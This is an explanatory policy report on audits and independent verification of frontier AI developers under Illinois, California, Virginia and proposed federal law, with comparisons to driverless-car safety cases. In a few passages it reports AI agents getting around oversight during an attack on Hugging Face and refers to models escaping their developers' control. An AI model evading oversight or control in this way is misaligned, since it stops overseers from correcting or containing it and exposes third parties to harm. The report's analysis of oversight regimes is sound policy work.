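In June Halden raises its threshold from 60 exercises to 75. It publishes the new framework within 30 days and justifies the change by saying that ordinary security tools now catch most of the attacks in the exercises. In August it releases a second model, which solved 70 exercises, without the extra safeguards that the January framework would have required.

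The auditor's team arrives in September and works in a locked room at Halden's offices. The team reads test records and minutes of release meetings, then checks the security staff's review log against a list of the computers that run agents. One group of computers is missing from the log for five weeks in the spring. The minutes also show that the executive in charge of the framework heard about the August release only after it happened.

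In November the auditor reports that Halden substantially complied with Section 10. The auditor describes the five missing weeks as a material deviation, explains that engineers set up the computers in a hurry, and recommends that security staff add each new machine to the log before anyone runs agents on it. In the section on internal controls, the auditor writes that the responsible executive lacks the power to delay a release. The auditor can describe the higher threshold but has no basis for calling it a deviation, because Halden changed its framework as the law allows.

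Halden publishes the summary and a redacted report in December. The attorney general could now seek a penalty of up to $1 million for the missing weeks. The auditor's finding of substantial compliance would not necessarily protect Halden, because the penalty clause covers any developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and does not contain the word "substantially". The law firm Cooley warns clients that regulators may use audit reports to guide enforcement, and suggests considering the role of legal privilege before the first audit.

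The Act does not define "substantially complied" or "material", so a different auditor might have treated five weeks as too minor to report. It also does not set a deadline for finishing an audit or specify the period an audit must cover, so some developers may not publish a first report until 2029.

Halden's release of the August model was lawful throughout. The Act does not allow any official to withdraw a model because of a bad audit.

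### Does the auditor have to say that a model is safe?

Under the Illinois Act, a developer's framework must describe how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model. The developer judges whether the mitigations are adequate, and the auditor checks that the review took place. The Act does not require the auditor to say that a model is safe enough to release, to test its abilities, or to decide whether a threshold of 60 or 75 exercises is the right one. Cooley expects AI audits to involve verifying that safeguards work in practice, and some auditors may do this, but it is not among the Act's required findings.

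Some parts of the Act bring the auditor closer to questions of safety. The assessment of internal controls lets an auditor criticise a company that has broken no promise, as with Halden's powerless executive. Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Halden told the public that its August model posed no serious hacking risk, the auditor would have to look at the test results to judge whether that was misleading. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so Halden could be wrong without breaking the law.

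The Act also requires the framework to address risks from models used inside the company, including models that get around oversight. OpenAI's agents got around oversight before and during the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor could at least have asked where OpenAI's framework covered internal tests and whether staff had followed it. But the Act requires the framework only to describe how the developer "approaches" the subject, so the description can be thin.

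The NYU Stern Center argues that the audits will serve their purpose only if developers publish concrete frameworks and auditors improve their methods and terms of engagement. Several companies' frameworks contain vague commitments such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which an auditor cannot check because the wording doesn't require the company to do anything. The center suggests that the emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. It also wants other states to set minimum standards for the frameworks. Guidance would help auditors work more consistently, but without minimum standards for frameworks, a developer could still pass an audit by promising very little.

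### California's register of auditors

California now has two laws about auditors but still does not require a frontier developer to hire one. Both became law on September 9, 2026, as chapters 178 and 179 of that year's statutes.

California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The scheme is voluntary and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how auditors can apply for IVO status, what criteria they must meet and when they can lose that status.

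To help identify standards, the agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must report the groups' findings to the legislature, but SB 813 sets no deadline for the report and does not require the groups to agree on what counts as safe.

An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The minimum set would have covered compliance with California law, and the advanced set would have identified systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum and reflected emerging best practice. Auditors using the advanced set would have performed something close to an adequacy assessment, against a standard that the developer had not written. The enacted law includes neither the commission nor the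 two sets of standards, although the working groups could still recommend something similar.

SB 813 expressly says that no one has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California. It does give developers one legal reason to want an audit, because in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an auditor applied a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

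The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, no one may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Earlier versions of the bill gave a 2027 date.

AB 1405 covers any audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That would seem to include a voluntary check of whether a developer had followed its SB 53 framework. A researcher who only measures how well a model can hack would probably not need to register. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the law too broadly, as prohibiting any unregistered person from conducting an AI audit.

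To register, an auditor gives the agency its contact details, the standards it uses and the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods. The registry must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement by California. The law requires auditors to use competent staff and avoid conflicts of interest, but the agency does not have to test an applicant's ability before issuing a registration number. The agency can investigate reports of misconduct and remove an auditor from the registry.

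AB 1405 also sets rules for the auditor's report, and in one respect they are better than those in Illinois. The auditor must describe the limits of the audit, including anything within its scope that the team did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access available. If Halden had refused to let its auditor see the spring records, the auditor would have had to disclose that gap under California's rules. Illinois requires the auditor to describe the information reviewed, so a reader would have to work out what was missing. However, AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the company but does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state.

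Illinois's audit requirement takes effect a year before California's registration requirement for auditors. Once both are in force, an auditor who checks only compliance with Illinois law may not have to register in California, even when visiting a developer's headquarters there, because AB 1405 appears to concern compliance with California law. But the two states' framework requirements are very similar, so a developer will probably want one audit to cover both, which will require a registered auditor.

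### Virginia's study of licensing

Delegate Cliff Hayes of Virginia proposed a licensing system, which is stronger than a registry. His original bill would have let organizations apply to the state's information technology agency for a licence to act as an independent verification organization (IVO), according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB797* (2026). The version that passed only ordered a study. Fathom (2026), an organization that promotes IVOs, reported votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0 in the two chambers. FastDemocracy (2026), a bill-tracking service, lists the governor's approval on April 8, 2026, and an effective date of July 1.

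The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) requires the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to examine whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and what effects it would have. The commission must consider how serious the risks are, whether anyone can measure them, which standards exist and how much the scheme would cost. It considers licensing only if it first recommends a framework. The commission is free to advise against licensing legislation, although the Transparency Coalition describes the law as an instruction to recommend it. The law sets a deadline of November 1, 2026, for the commission's report to the legislature.

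Virginia's study covers more kinds of AI than the Illinois law. Illinois audits concern catastrophic risks from the largest developers' models. Virginia's commission had to consider checks of any AI model or application against best practice for preventing personal injury and property damage. Such a scheme could cover a faulty medical app that injured one patient. It would protect people from many more everyday harms, but auditors would have far more systems to check and would need different expertise for each kind.

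In October, Kutner (2026) reported in *Delegate* that Hayes expected Virginia to regulate AI in 2027. The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, a separate legislative body, was making its own recommendations on AI at the time. A sponsor's prediction does not guarantee that Virginia will license auditors, especially since legislators had just replaced a licensing bill with a study.

### The first year of SB 53

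*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should implement SB 53. It describes the law as a response to a dilemma in which legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait for better evidence may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, and gives public bodies ways to check the companies' claims.

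The study describes the law as a sound but insufficient first step, noting that dangers that were hypothetical when it passed were documented within a year. It recommends that California strengthen the organizations that evaluate AI and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends preparing for AI systems that fully automate AI research, which could make the technology advance much faster than regulators expect.

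Several contributors to the study have since moved to organizations with an interest in the outcome. One author now works for Anthropic, another works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. A reader might expect people close to companies and regulators to favour a law that relies on both, though this does not make the study wrong.

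According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, much of SB 53's effect depends on decisions California has yet to make: which companies the law should cover, how to sort urgent incident reports from trivial ones, and how detailed a framework must be. The level of detail California requires will also affect the Illinois audits. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the laws in California, New York and Illinois together amount to a national standard in practice, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. A developer that writes one framework for all three will write it to satisfy the strictest regulator, so if California insists on specific tests and thresholds, auditors in Illinois will have specific commitments to check.

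## What the White House and Congress have asked auditors to do

The Illinois law lists what an auditor must report, but no comparable federal requirement is in force. Six companies will hire auditors under a voluntary White House accord, and the detailed federal requirements are all in bills that have not become law.

### The June executive order

The Trump administration asked to test models itself before it asked companies to hire auditors. On June 2, 2026, the president signed Executive Order 14409, which invites the most advanced developers to let the federal government examine a new model for up to 30 days before anyone else can use it. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, said the order aims to oversee the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. The state laws also cover biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control.

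Like the testing that CAISI already did under its agreements with five developers, this is evaluation and not an audit of the company.

The order states that it will not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. An opinion article in American Courant quotes this passage but argues that the order sets up a standing arrangement much more burdensome than "voluntary" suggests. What happened in June supports that reading. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, reports that on June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government. A developer may be legally free to refuse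 the 30-day test, but officials had just shown that they could restrict a model's release by other means. Stratfor worried that restricting releases would slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

Critics also object to the secrecy. The threshold that decides which models the order covers is classified. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished the framework for the tests in early August but declined to publish it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that this left unclear which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters for safety testing because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models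 before release.

Officials have a reason to keep the threshold secret. If they published the exact level of hacking ability that triggers a test, a developer could aim just below it, and a hostile government would learn what U.S. officials fear most. That does not explain why the public cannot know who runs the tests, what a developer receives afterward, or what happens if the testers and the developer disagree. Without those facts, a customer who hears that a model "went through federal testing" cannot tell whether the testers found nothing wrong, found a problem that the developer fixed, or ran out of time.

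### The September accord and its deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House on September 29. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord contained four commitments but no dates, according to Stan. The companies then met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. The White House published the resulting schedule on X on December 3.

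By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The pledges remain voluntary and, as Stan notes, set no deadline for auditors to finish. The published commitments do not specify which areas the technical controls must cover, so one company might focus on hacking and biology and another on keeping its agents inside their test environments. They also do not specify what happens if an auditor finds a problem, and no one has promised to delay a release, tell the government or publish the report.

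A company could therefore keep its promise on December 31 by signing a contract with an accounting firm to confirm, some time in 2027, that its internal safety team exists. A company that hired specialists to spend the year reading its agents' transcripts and attacking its safeguards would be keeping the same promise. The deadline for hiring an auditor also falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so an auditor who starts work in the first week of January may have only a roadmap and the company's existing safety framework to compare its practices with.

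The accord is still more useful than the promises companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. It calls for an auditor, who might examine the company as a whole, while the earlier promises concerned tests of models. It also includes dates, so in January anyone can ask each company whom it hired and for what work. A company that won't describe the work gives the public little reason for confidence.

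### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Members of Congress have been much more specific. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Much of the anger was over its three-year suspension of state laws on AI development. Roll Call reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

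The sponsors then put the part about frontier models into a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). They introduced it as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Scott Peters of California, a supporter, said in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that advice from researchers and civil society groups had made the bill better than the June draft.

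The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) imposes duties that increase with a developer's size. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. "Large" developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a compliance audit every year. "Very large" developers must do all of this and undergo an adequacy assessment at least every six months.

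The bill classifies developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Illinois uses only revenue, which must exceed $500 million in a year, so a start-up that has spent $2 billion on training and has just passed $50 million in revenue would need the federal audit but not the Illinois one. Halden, the invented company with $700 million in annual revenue, would be a large developer if it had spent enough, but its revenue is far too low for it to be a very large one.

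The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the computing and money thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. This limit is strange because the technology's costs keep falling. If a company learned to train a dangerous model for a tenth of today's price, the Under Secretary could not extend the rules to cover it unless Congress passed a new law.

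### The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit

The annual audit in Section 4 closely resembles the one in Illinois. Both require the auditor to determine whether the developer has "substantially complied," and both allow 30 days for publishing a redacted report.

The federal bill would give the auditor access to records, personnel and systems, in addition to the materials that Illinois promises. An auditor of Halden could then ask the engineers why one group of computers was missing from the security log, and could inspect those computers.

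The bill might also give the auditor a better framework to audit against. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, covering topics such as how a company sets its risk thresholds, decides whether to use a model internally and protects its model weights. Strict requirements could rule out the vague commitments that some frameworks now contain. But the bill only requires the regulations to address each topic, so a cautious Under Secretary could list the topics and leave the content to the companies.

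The FRONTIER Act would allow larger fines than Illinois does, up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Halden's five missing weeks of security logs could cost it up to $1 million in Illinois as a first violation, but up to $35 million under the FRONTIER Act.

The federal definition of a critical safety incident is also broader. It includes theft of model weights and "loss of control" of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The bill does not define loss of control, but OpenAI would have had more trouble arguing that the Hugging Face attack fell outside this definition than outside the Illinois one. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to believe it had happened, so the deadline would not have helped in cases that OpenAI did not notice for months.

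The July text seems to contradict itself about what officials may read. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the attorney general access to the audit report with the developer's redactions. Another requires a developer who redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. If the second clause covers audit reports, the Under Secretary would have a clear right to read them unredacted, which Illinois officials lack.

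### Adequacy assessments every six months

Section 5 goes well beyond any state law. It requires a very large developer to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO judges whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are good enough to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a standard that weighs a model's expected benefits against its risks. The IVO must consider models used only by the developer's staff as well as those on sale.

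Suppose Halden has grown into a very large developer. Its framework still requires extra safeguards only for a model that solves more than 75 of 100 hacking exercises. A compliance auditor had to accept that threshold because Halden was free to choose it, but the IVO does not have to accept it. The IVO tests the model that solved 70 exercises, concludes that it could already help amateurs carry out serious attacks, and recommends lowering the threshold to 60.

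On March 1 the IVO sends its report to Halden and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Halden cannot negotiate over the wording before the government sees it. Halden has 14 days to reply, and on March 15 it offers to lower the threshold to 68. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on the offer, and on March 22 it writes that 68 is still too high. By March 31 Halden must send the Under Secretary that opinion and a summary of the main findings, and must publish a redacted version of the original report. If an official thinks Halden has redacted too much, the Under Secretary can read the full text and decide.

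The Attorney General can fine a developer for refusing to hire an IVO, withholding access, missing a deadline or misleading the government in its response, but no clause expressly allows a fine for having inadequate safeguards or rejecting the IVO's advice. The Under Secretary's regulations must include "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears among the rules for IVOs and may refer to correcting the IVO's own failings. Unless the regulations fill this gap, Halden could keep its threshold of 68 and accept the embarrassment.

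Embarrassment may be enough for a company that sells to banks and hospitals. The report would also be awkward evidence if a model that scored between 60 and 68 later caused harm. But a developer competing closely for customers could decide that a few months of bad publicity would hurt it less than a delayed release.

The IVO decides how often to report according to the risk, with at most six months between reports. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident or a major change to a model. If the IVO learns that its last favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to send a supplementary report. This is a sensible way to deal with audit findings going out of date, but an IVO that looks at the company only twice a year and waits to be told of changes in between will seldom learn of anything that requires a supplementary report.

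Developers would not have to wait for an assessment before releasing a model. A company could release a model in April and not learn until September that its safeguards were inadequate.

The assessments would also start late. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers have up to a year after the first licence is issued to hire an IVO. Even if the first licence were issued on the same day as the rules, the hiring deadline would be about 18 months after enactment, and the first report might be due six months after that.

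### Emergency orders

If an IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary can also do so without a report from an IVO.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, but could skip this step if there was no time. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, where the government would have to show that it had adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. Courts could review a final order, but they could review a provisional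 order only after a final order had replaced it, except in constitutional challenges. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

These rules respond to complaints about how the government handled Fable 5. An emergency order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to justify a restriction on other grounds, such as ordinary export policy, and a court would have to decide whether to believe them.

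An IVO could find a serious problem that does not meet the "imminent" standard. For example, it might find that a developer's protection against theft is poor and that thieves could copy a dangerous model within the next two years. A good auditor would probably make this kind of finding most often, but the Secretary would struggle to call the danger present or impending.

### Trahan's revision

By early December Trahan had published a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues report that, unlike the July text, it would not override stronger state laws. The override mattered to Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor. He has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

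The revised bill still relies on IVOs and lets the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three serious bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. An IVO would have to decide for itself how much safety is enough, and a developer that disagreed could argue, with some justification, that Congress had never settled the question.

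### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. It would also make the practice public, since Congress would have to specify who needs approval.

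Both the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act rely on IVOs, but under the MONITOR Act a developer with a finished model would be waiting for the IVO's results, and each week of waiting would cost the developer money. The IVO would therefore have more influence than under the FRONTIER Act, but it would also face more pressure to finish quickly and report no problems.

The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on November 19, followed by a discussion draft. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says that "no industry gets to police itself" and Beyer says that the sponsors are still asking experts for comments. It is the only one of the three proposals with formal support from both parties, because Maloy is a Utah Republican.

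The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before the company released it or used it internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. If the final text makes this liability strict, a company in Hugging Face's position could claim compensation without proving that the developer had been careless, which would give developers a reason to look for problems that no evaluator had thought of.

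The draft would also let CAISI require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" of their work. As Hashim and colleagues point out, this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Checking compliance would be a new task for evaluators, who would have to find out how much of a company's research its AI agents were doing and whether the people who approved the agents' work understood it.

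The evaluators would be independent of the developer, so this is third-party checking, but private auditors would have a much smaller role. The bill would prevent developers from shopping around for an easy auditor, but it depends on whether CAISI, with its small budget, can find people capable of testing frontier models at every major developer at the same time. A future administration could also underfund the programme or appoint evaluators who did not want to find problems.

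Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's biggest problem. The Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency orders, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin. That is slow, but the adequacy assessments in the July FRONTIER Act are about as slow. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act tomorrow, Illinois would still begin its audits several months before most of the federal rules applied.

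### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

Anthropic has drafted its own bill. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes Politico's account. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate a developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have to report any imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

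The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Officials would have to prove the danger in court, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

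Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill contained the "sensible policies" the company had been recommending to lawmakers since June.

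Anthropic's draft is closer to the FRONTIER Act than the reaction suggests. Like the draft, the act's July text allowed the government to block a model only for an imminent catastrophic risk, with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and let developers pay their auditors. The main difference is that the act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model on a preliminary finding and defend the decision later, while the draft would keep the model available until a judge was convinced. The draft would also require evaluators only to register, a much lower bar than a licence. Both differences would matter in an emergency, when the evidence would probably be incomplete and the government would need good evaluators.

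When OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act in September, the bill still overrode state laws. According to Hashim and colleagues, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since called for standards that keep people in control of advanced AI. Such standards are close to what the SAFE AI draft would let CAISI impose, but calling for them does not commit OpenAI to supporting a law that enforces them.

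### The proposals compared

The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act except where an entry mentions the revision. The entries for the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts follow Hashim and colleagues, and those for Anthropic's draft follow Bot Mutiny and Stanciuc.

| Proposal | Who tests | What they must establish | When | Who can block a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors for large developers; licensed IVOs as well for very large ones | Whether the developer followed its framework; for very large developers, also whether its safeguards are adequate | Compliance every year; adequacy at least every six months; neither has to come before release | Secretary of Commerce, for an imminent catastrophic risk | July text overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports; revision keeps stronger state laws |
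| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Whether a model should receive federal approval | Before release | The government, by refusing approval | Keeps stronger state laws |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Whether a model meets government safety standards | Before release or internal use, once the rules take effect | Secretary of Commerce | Keeps stronger state laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Whether the developer or its models pose a listed imminent risk | Periodically | The government, if it persuades a court of an imminent risk | Overrides some state laws; Anthropic has promised to rewrite this part |

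Of these proposals, only the SAFE AI draft gives evaluators a safety standard that the government has set in advance. ARI and its allies made this their first demand in the September letter, asking the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding rules. They also wanted outsiders to examine models before companies use them internally, which the SAFE AI draft would require.

The SAFE AI draft would have officials write safety standards for general-purpose models within about 18 months, but specialists have not yet agreed on how to measure most of the dangers. If officials failed to write the standards, evaluators would have to rely on their own judgment of how much risk is acceptable, much as an IVO would under the FRONTIER Act.

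### Federal override of state law

The president has wanted Congress to override state AI laws since before the frontier bills existed. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he told his advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal policy that would override them, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The firm says the final order limited this request in ways an earlier draft had not, after many members of Congress, including Republicans, objected.

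In 2026, the Great American AI Act proposed suspending state AI laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act, in July, proposed a narrower override with no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, enforce general consumer and privacy laws, and decide which AI systems their own agencies buy. In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that combined an override with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

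The July override was aimed at the Illinois audit requirement and the frameworks that California makes developers publish. The bill said that no state could "adopt or enforce" such obligations, which suggests that it would override existing laws too, but the word "new" would let a state argue that a law passed before the federal one was exempt. California's register of auditors might have remained in force either way, because it imposes duties on auditors and the override concerned duties on developers.

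Supporters of overriding state laws have a reasonable argument about cost, because two states with slightly different audit rules could make a company pay for two audits that give the public the same information. States would also have lost little of substance on auditing under the July bill. It required a compliance audit very similar to the one in Illinois, with better access and higher fines, and added adequacy assessments for the largest companies. State attorneys general could have signed up to receive the reports and sued under the federal law themselves.

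The stronger objection is that if the first federal audits turned out to be shallow, Illinois could not demand better ones, and Congress has been slow to pass laws. A weak Under Secretary could also license IVOs with low standards for the whole country. In their letter, ARI and its allies ask Congress for minimum standards that states can exceed, and Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act in the same way.

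By December, the opponents of an override were winning on paper, since none of the three leading bills would displace stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this remarkable. But an override is easier to leave out of a bill than to keep out during negotiations, when Republican votes may depend on it and developers will be asking for a single set of rules. The bills also have little time left, because the current Congress ends in early January 2027 and any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again in the next one.

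## Safe operating limits in cars, medical devices and banking

The evaluators in the federal bills would have to judge models that people can use for almost anything. Regulators of cars, medical devices and banks usually start with a narrower use. The company describes the product's intended use and gathers evidence that it works for that purpose. Someone watches for signs that the product is moving outside that use, and a fallback is in place if it does, such as a human doctor taking over or the car pulling to the side of the road.

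### Where a driverless car may drive

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. AFcampus shuttle built for dry daylight has a much smaller domain than a robotaxi that crosses a city at night in the rain. If the robotaxi meets fog it cannot handle, no one inside can take over, so the car has to bring itself to a safe state, called a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over. Stopping in a live freeway lane does not qualify, so the developer also needs evidence that this fallback works.

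No federal official approves a robotaxi's operational design domain. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes vehicle standards mainly with human drivers in mind, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and deals with automated vehicles largely by investigating and recalling them. States decide whether the cars may operate, and their rules differ widely.

A manufacturer cannot deploy an autonomous vehicle on California's public roads until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles has approved its application. The manufacturer must describe the vehicle's operational design domain and certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside it. The government therefore does the checking, although most of the evidence comes from the company. Automotive Fleet reports that updated rules from 2026 also provide for temporary no-entry zones during an incident.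 Automated cars already inside the zone must leave, so the limit can change while a car is on the road.

### Safety cases and the abandoned AV STEP programme

UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the safety organization Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, asks the developer to argue in a safety case that a car drives safely on its permitted roads, which a map of those roads does not show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The developer divides a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them.

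Suppose a developer claims that its robotaxis will not endanger road crews on freeways. It might argue that the cars receive notice of planned closures, recognise cones and signs when there was no notice, and slow down when detection is uncertain. To support the claim about cones, it could offer track tests, simulations and records of real encounters. A good assessor would look for gaps, for example by asking what happens when a truck hides the first few cones.

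UL 4600 also expects developers to choose measurements that would expose a false claim once the cars are in service. The obvious measurement here is how often a car enters a closed lane. If the safety case assumes this almost never happens and cars in the fleet do it several times in a month, the developer has to fix the cars or withdraw the claim.

The standard sets no required test mileage or acceptable crash rate, so two developers can follow it and accept different levels of risk. It calls for an independent assessment of the safety case, but the assessor may come from a sufficiently separate part of the same company.

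In January 2025, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), known as AV STEP, proposed a voluntary national program for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, it would have been open both to companies whose vehicles met federal standards and to those that needed an exemption. Independent assessors would have examined each applicant's safety case and its safety management system, meaning the company's routines for finding and controlling hazards. NHTSA would have used their findings to decide whether to admit the applicant and on what terms.

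AV STEP would have divided the work between private experts and a government agency much as the FRONTIER Act does. It could have shown whether such assessors find problems that the company and the agency miss, but NHTSA withdrew it without ever running it. In its notice, NHTSA gave as its reasons its own re-evaluation, the public comments and progress in its other work on automated driving. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reported the withdrawal alongside a plan to adapt the brake rules to cars without pedals. As of December 2026, the United States has no federal programme of independent assessment for driverless cars.

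### Waymo's removal from California freeways

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had permission to use California's freeways until November 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had expanded the company's permitted area a year earlier. Waymo had previously been limited to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north and mainly to the city of Los Angeles in the south, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. A Waymo map shows the larger operational design domain in Northern California that the DMV approved on November 21, 2025.

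Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six occasions in April 2026 when the company's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars received information about closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

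The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on June 8 a more senior internal board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles for a software update. Updated cars were supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when they detected a possible one. Waymo told NHTSA that it began returning to freeways on June 25. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, dates the return in California and Arizona to late July and early August.

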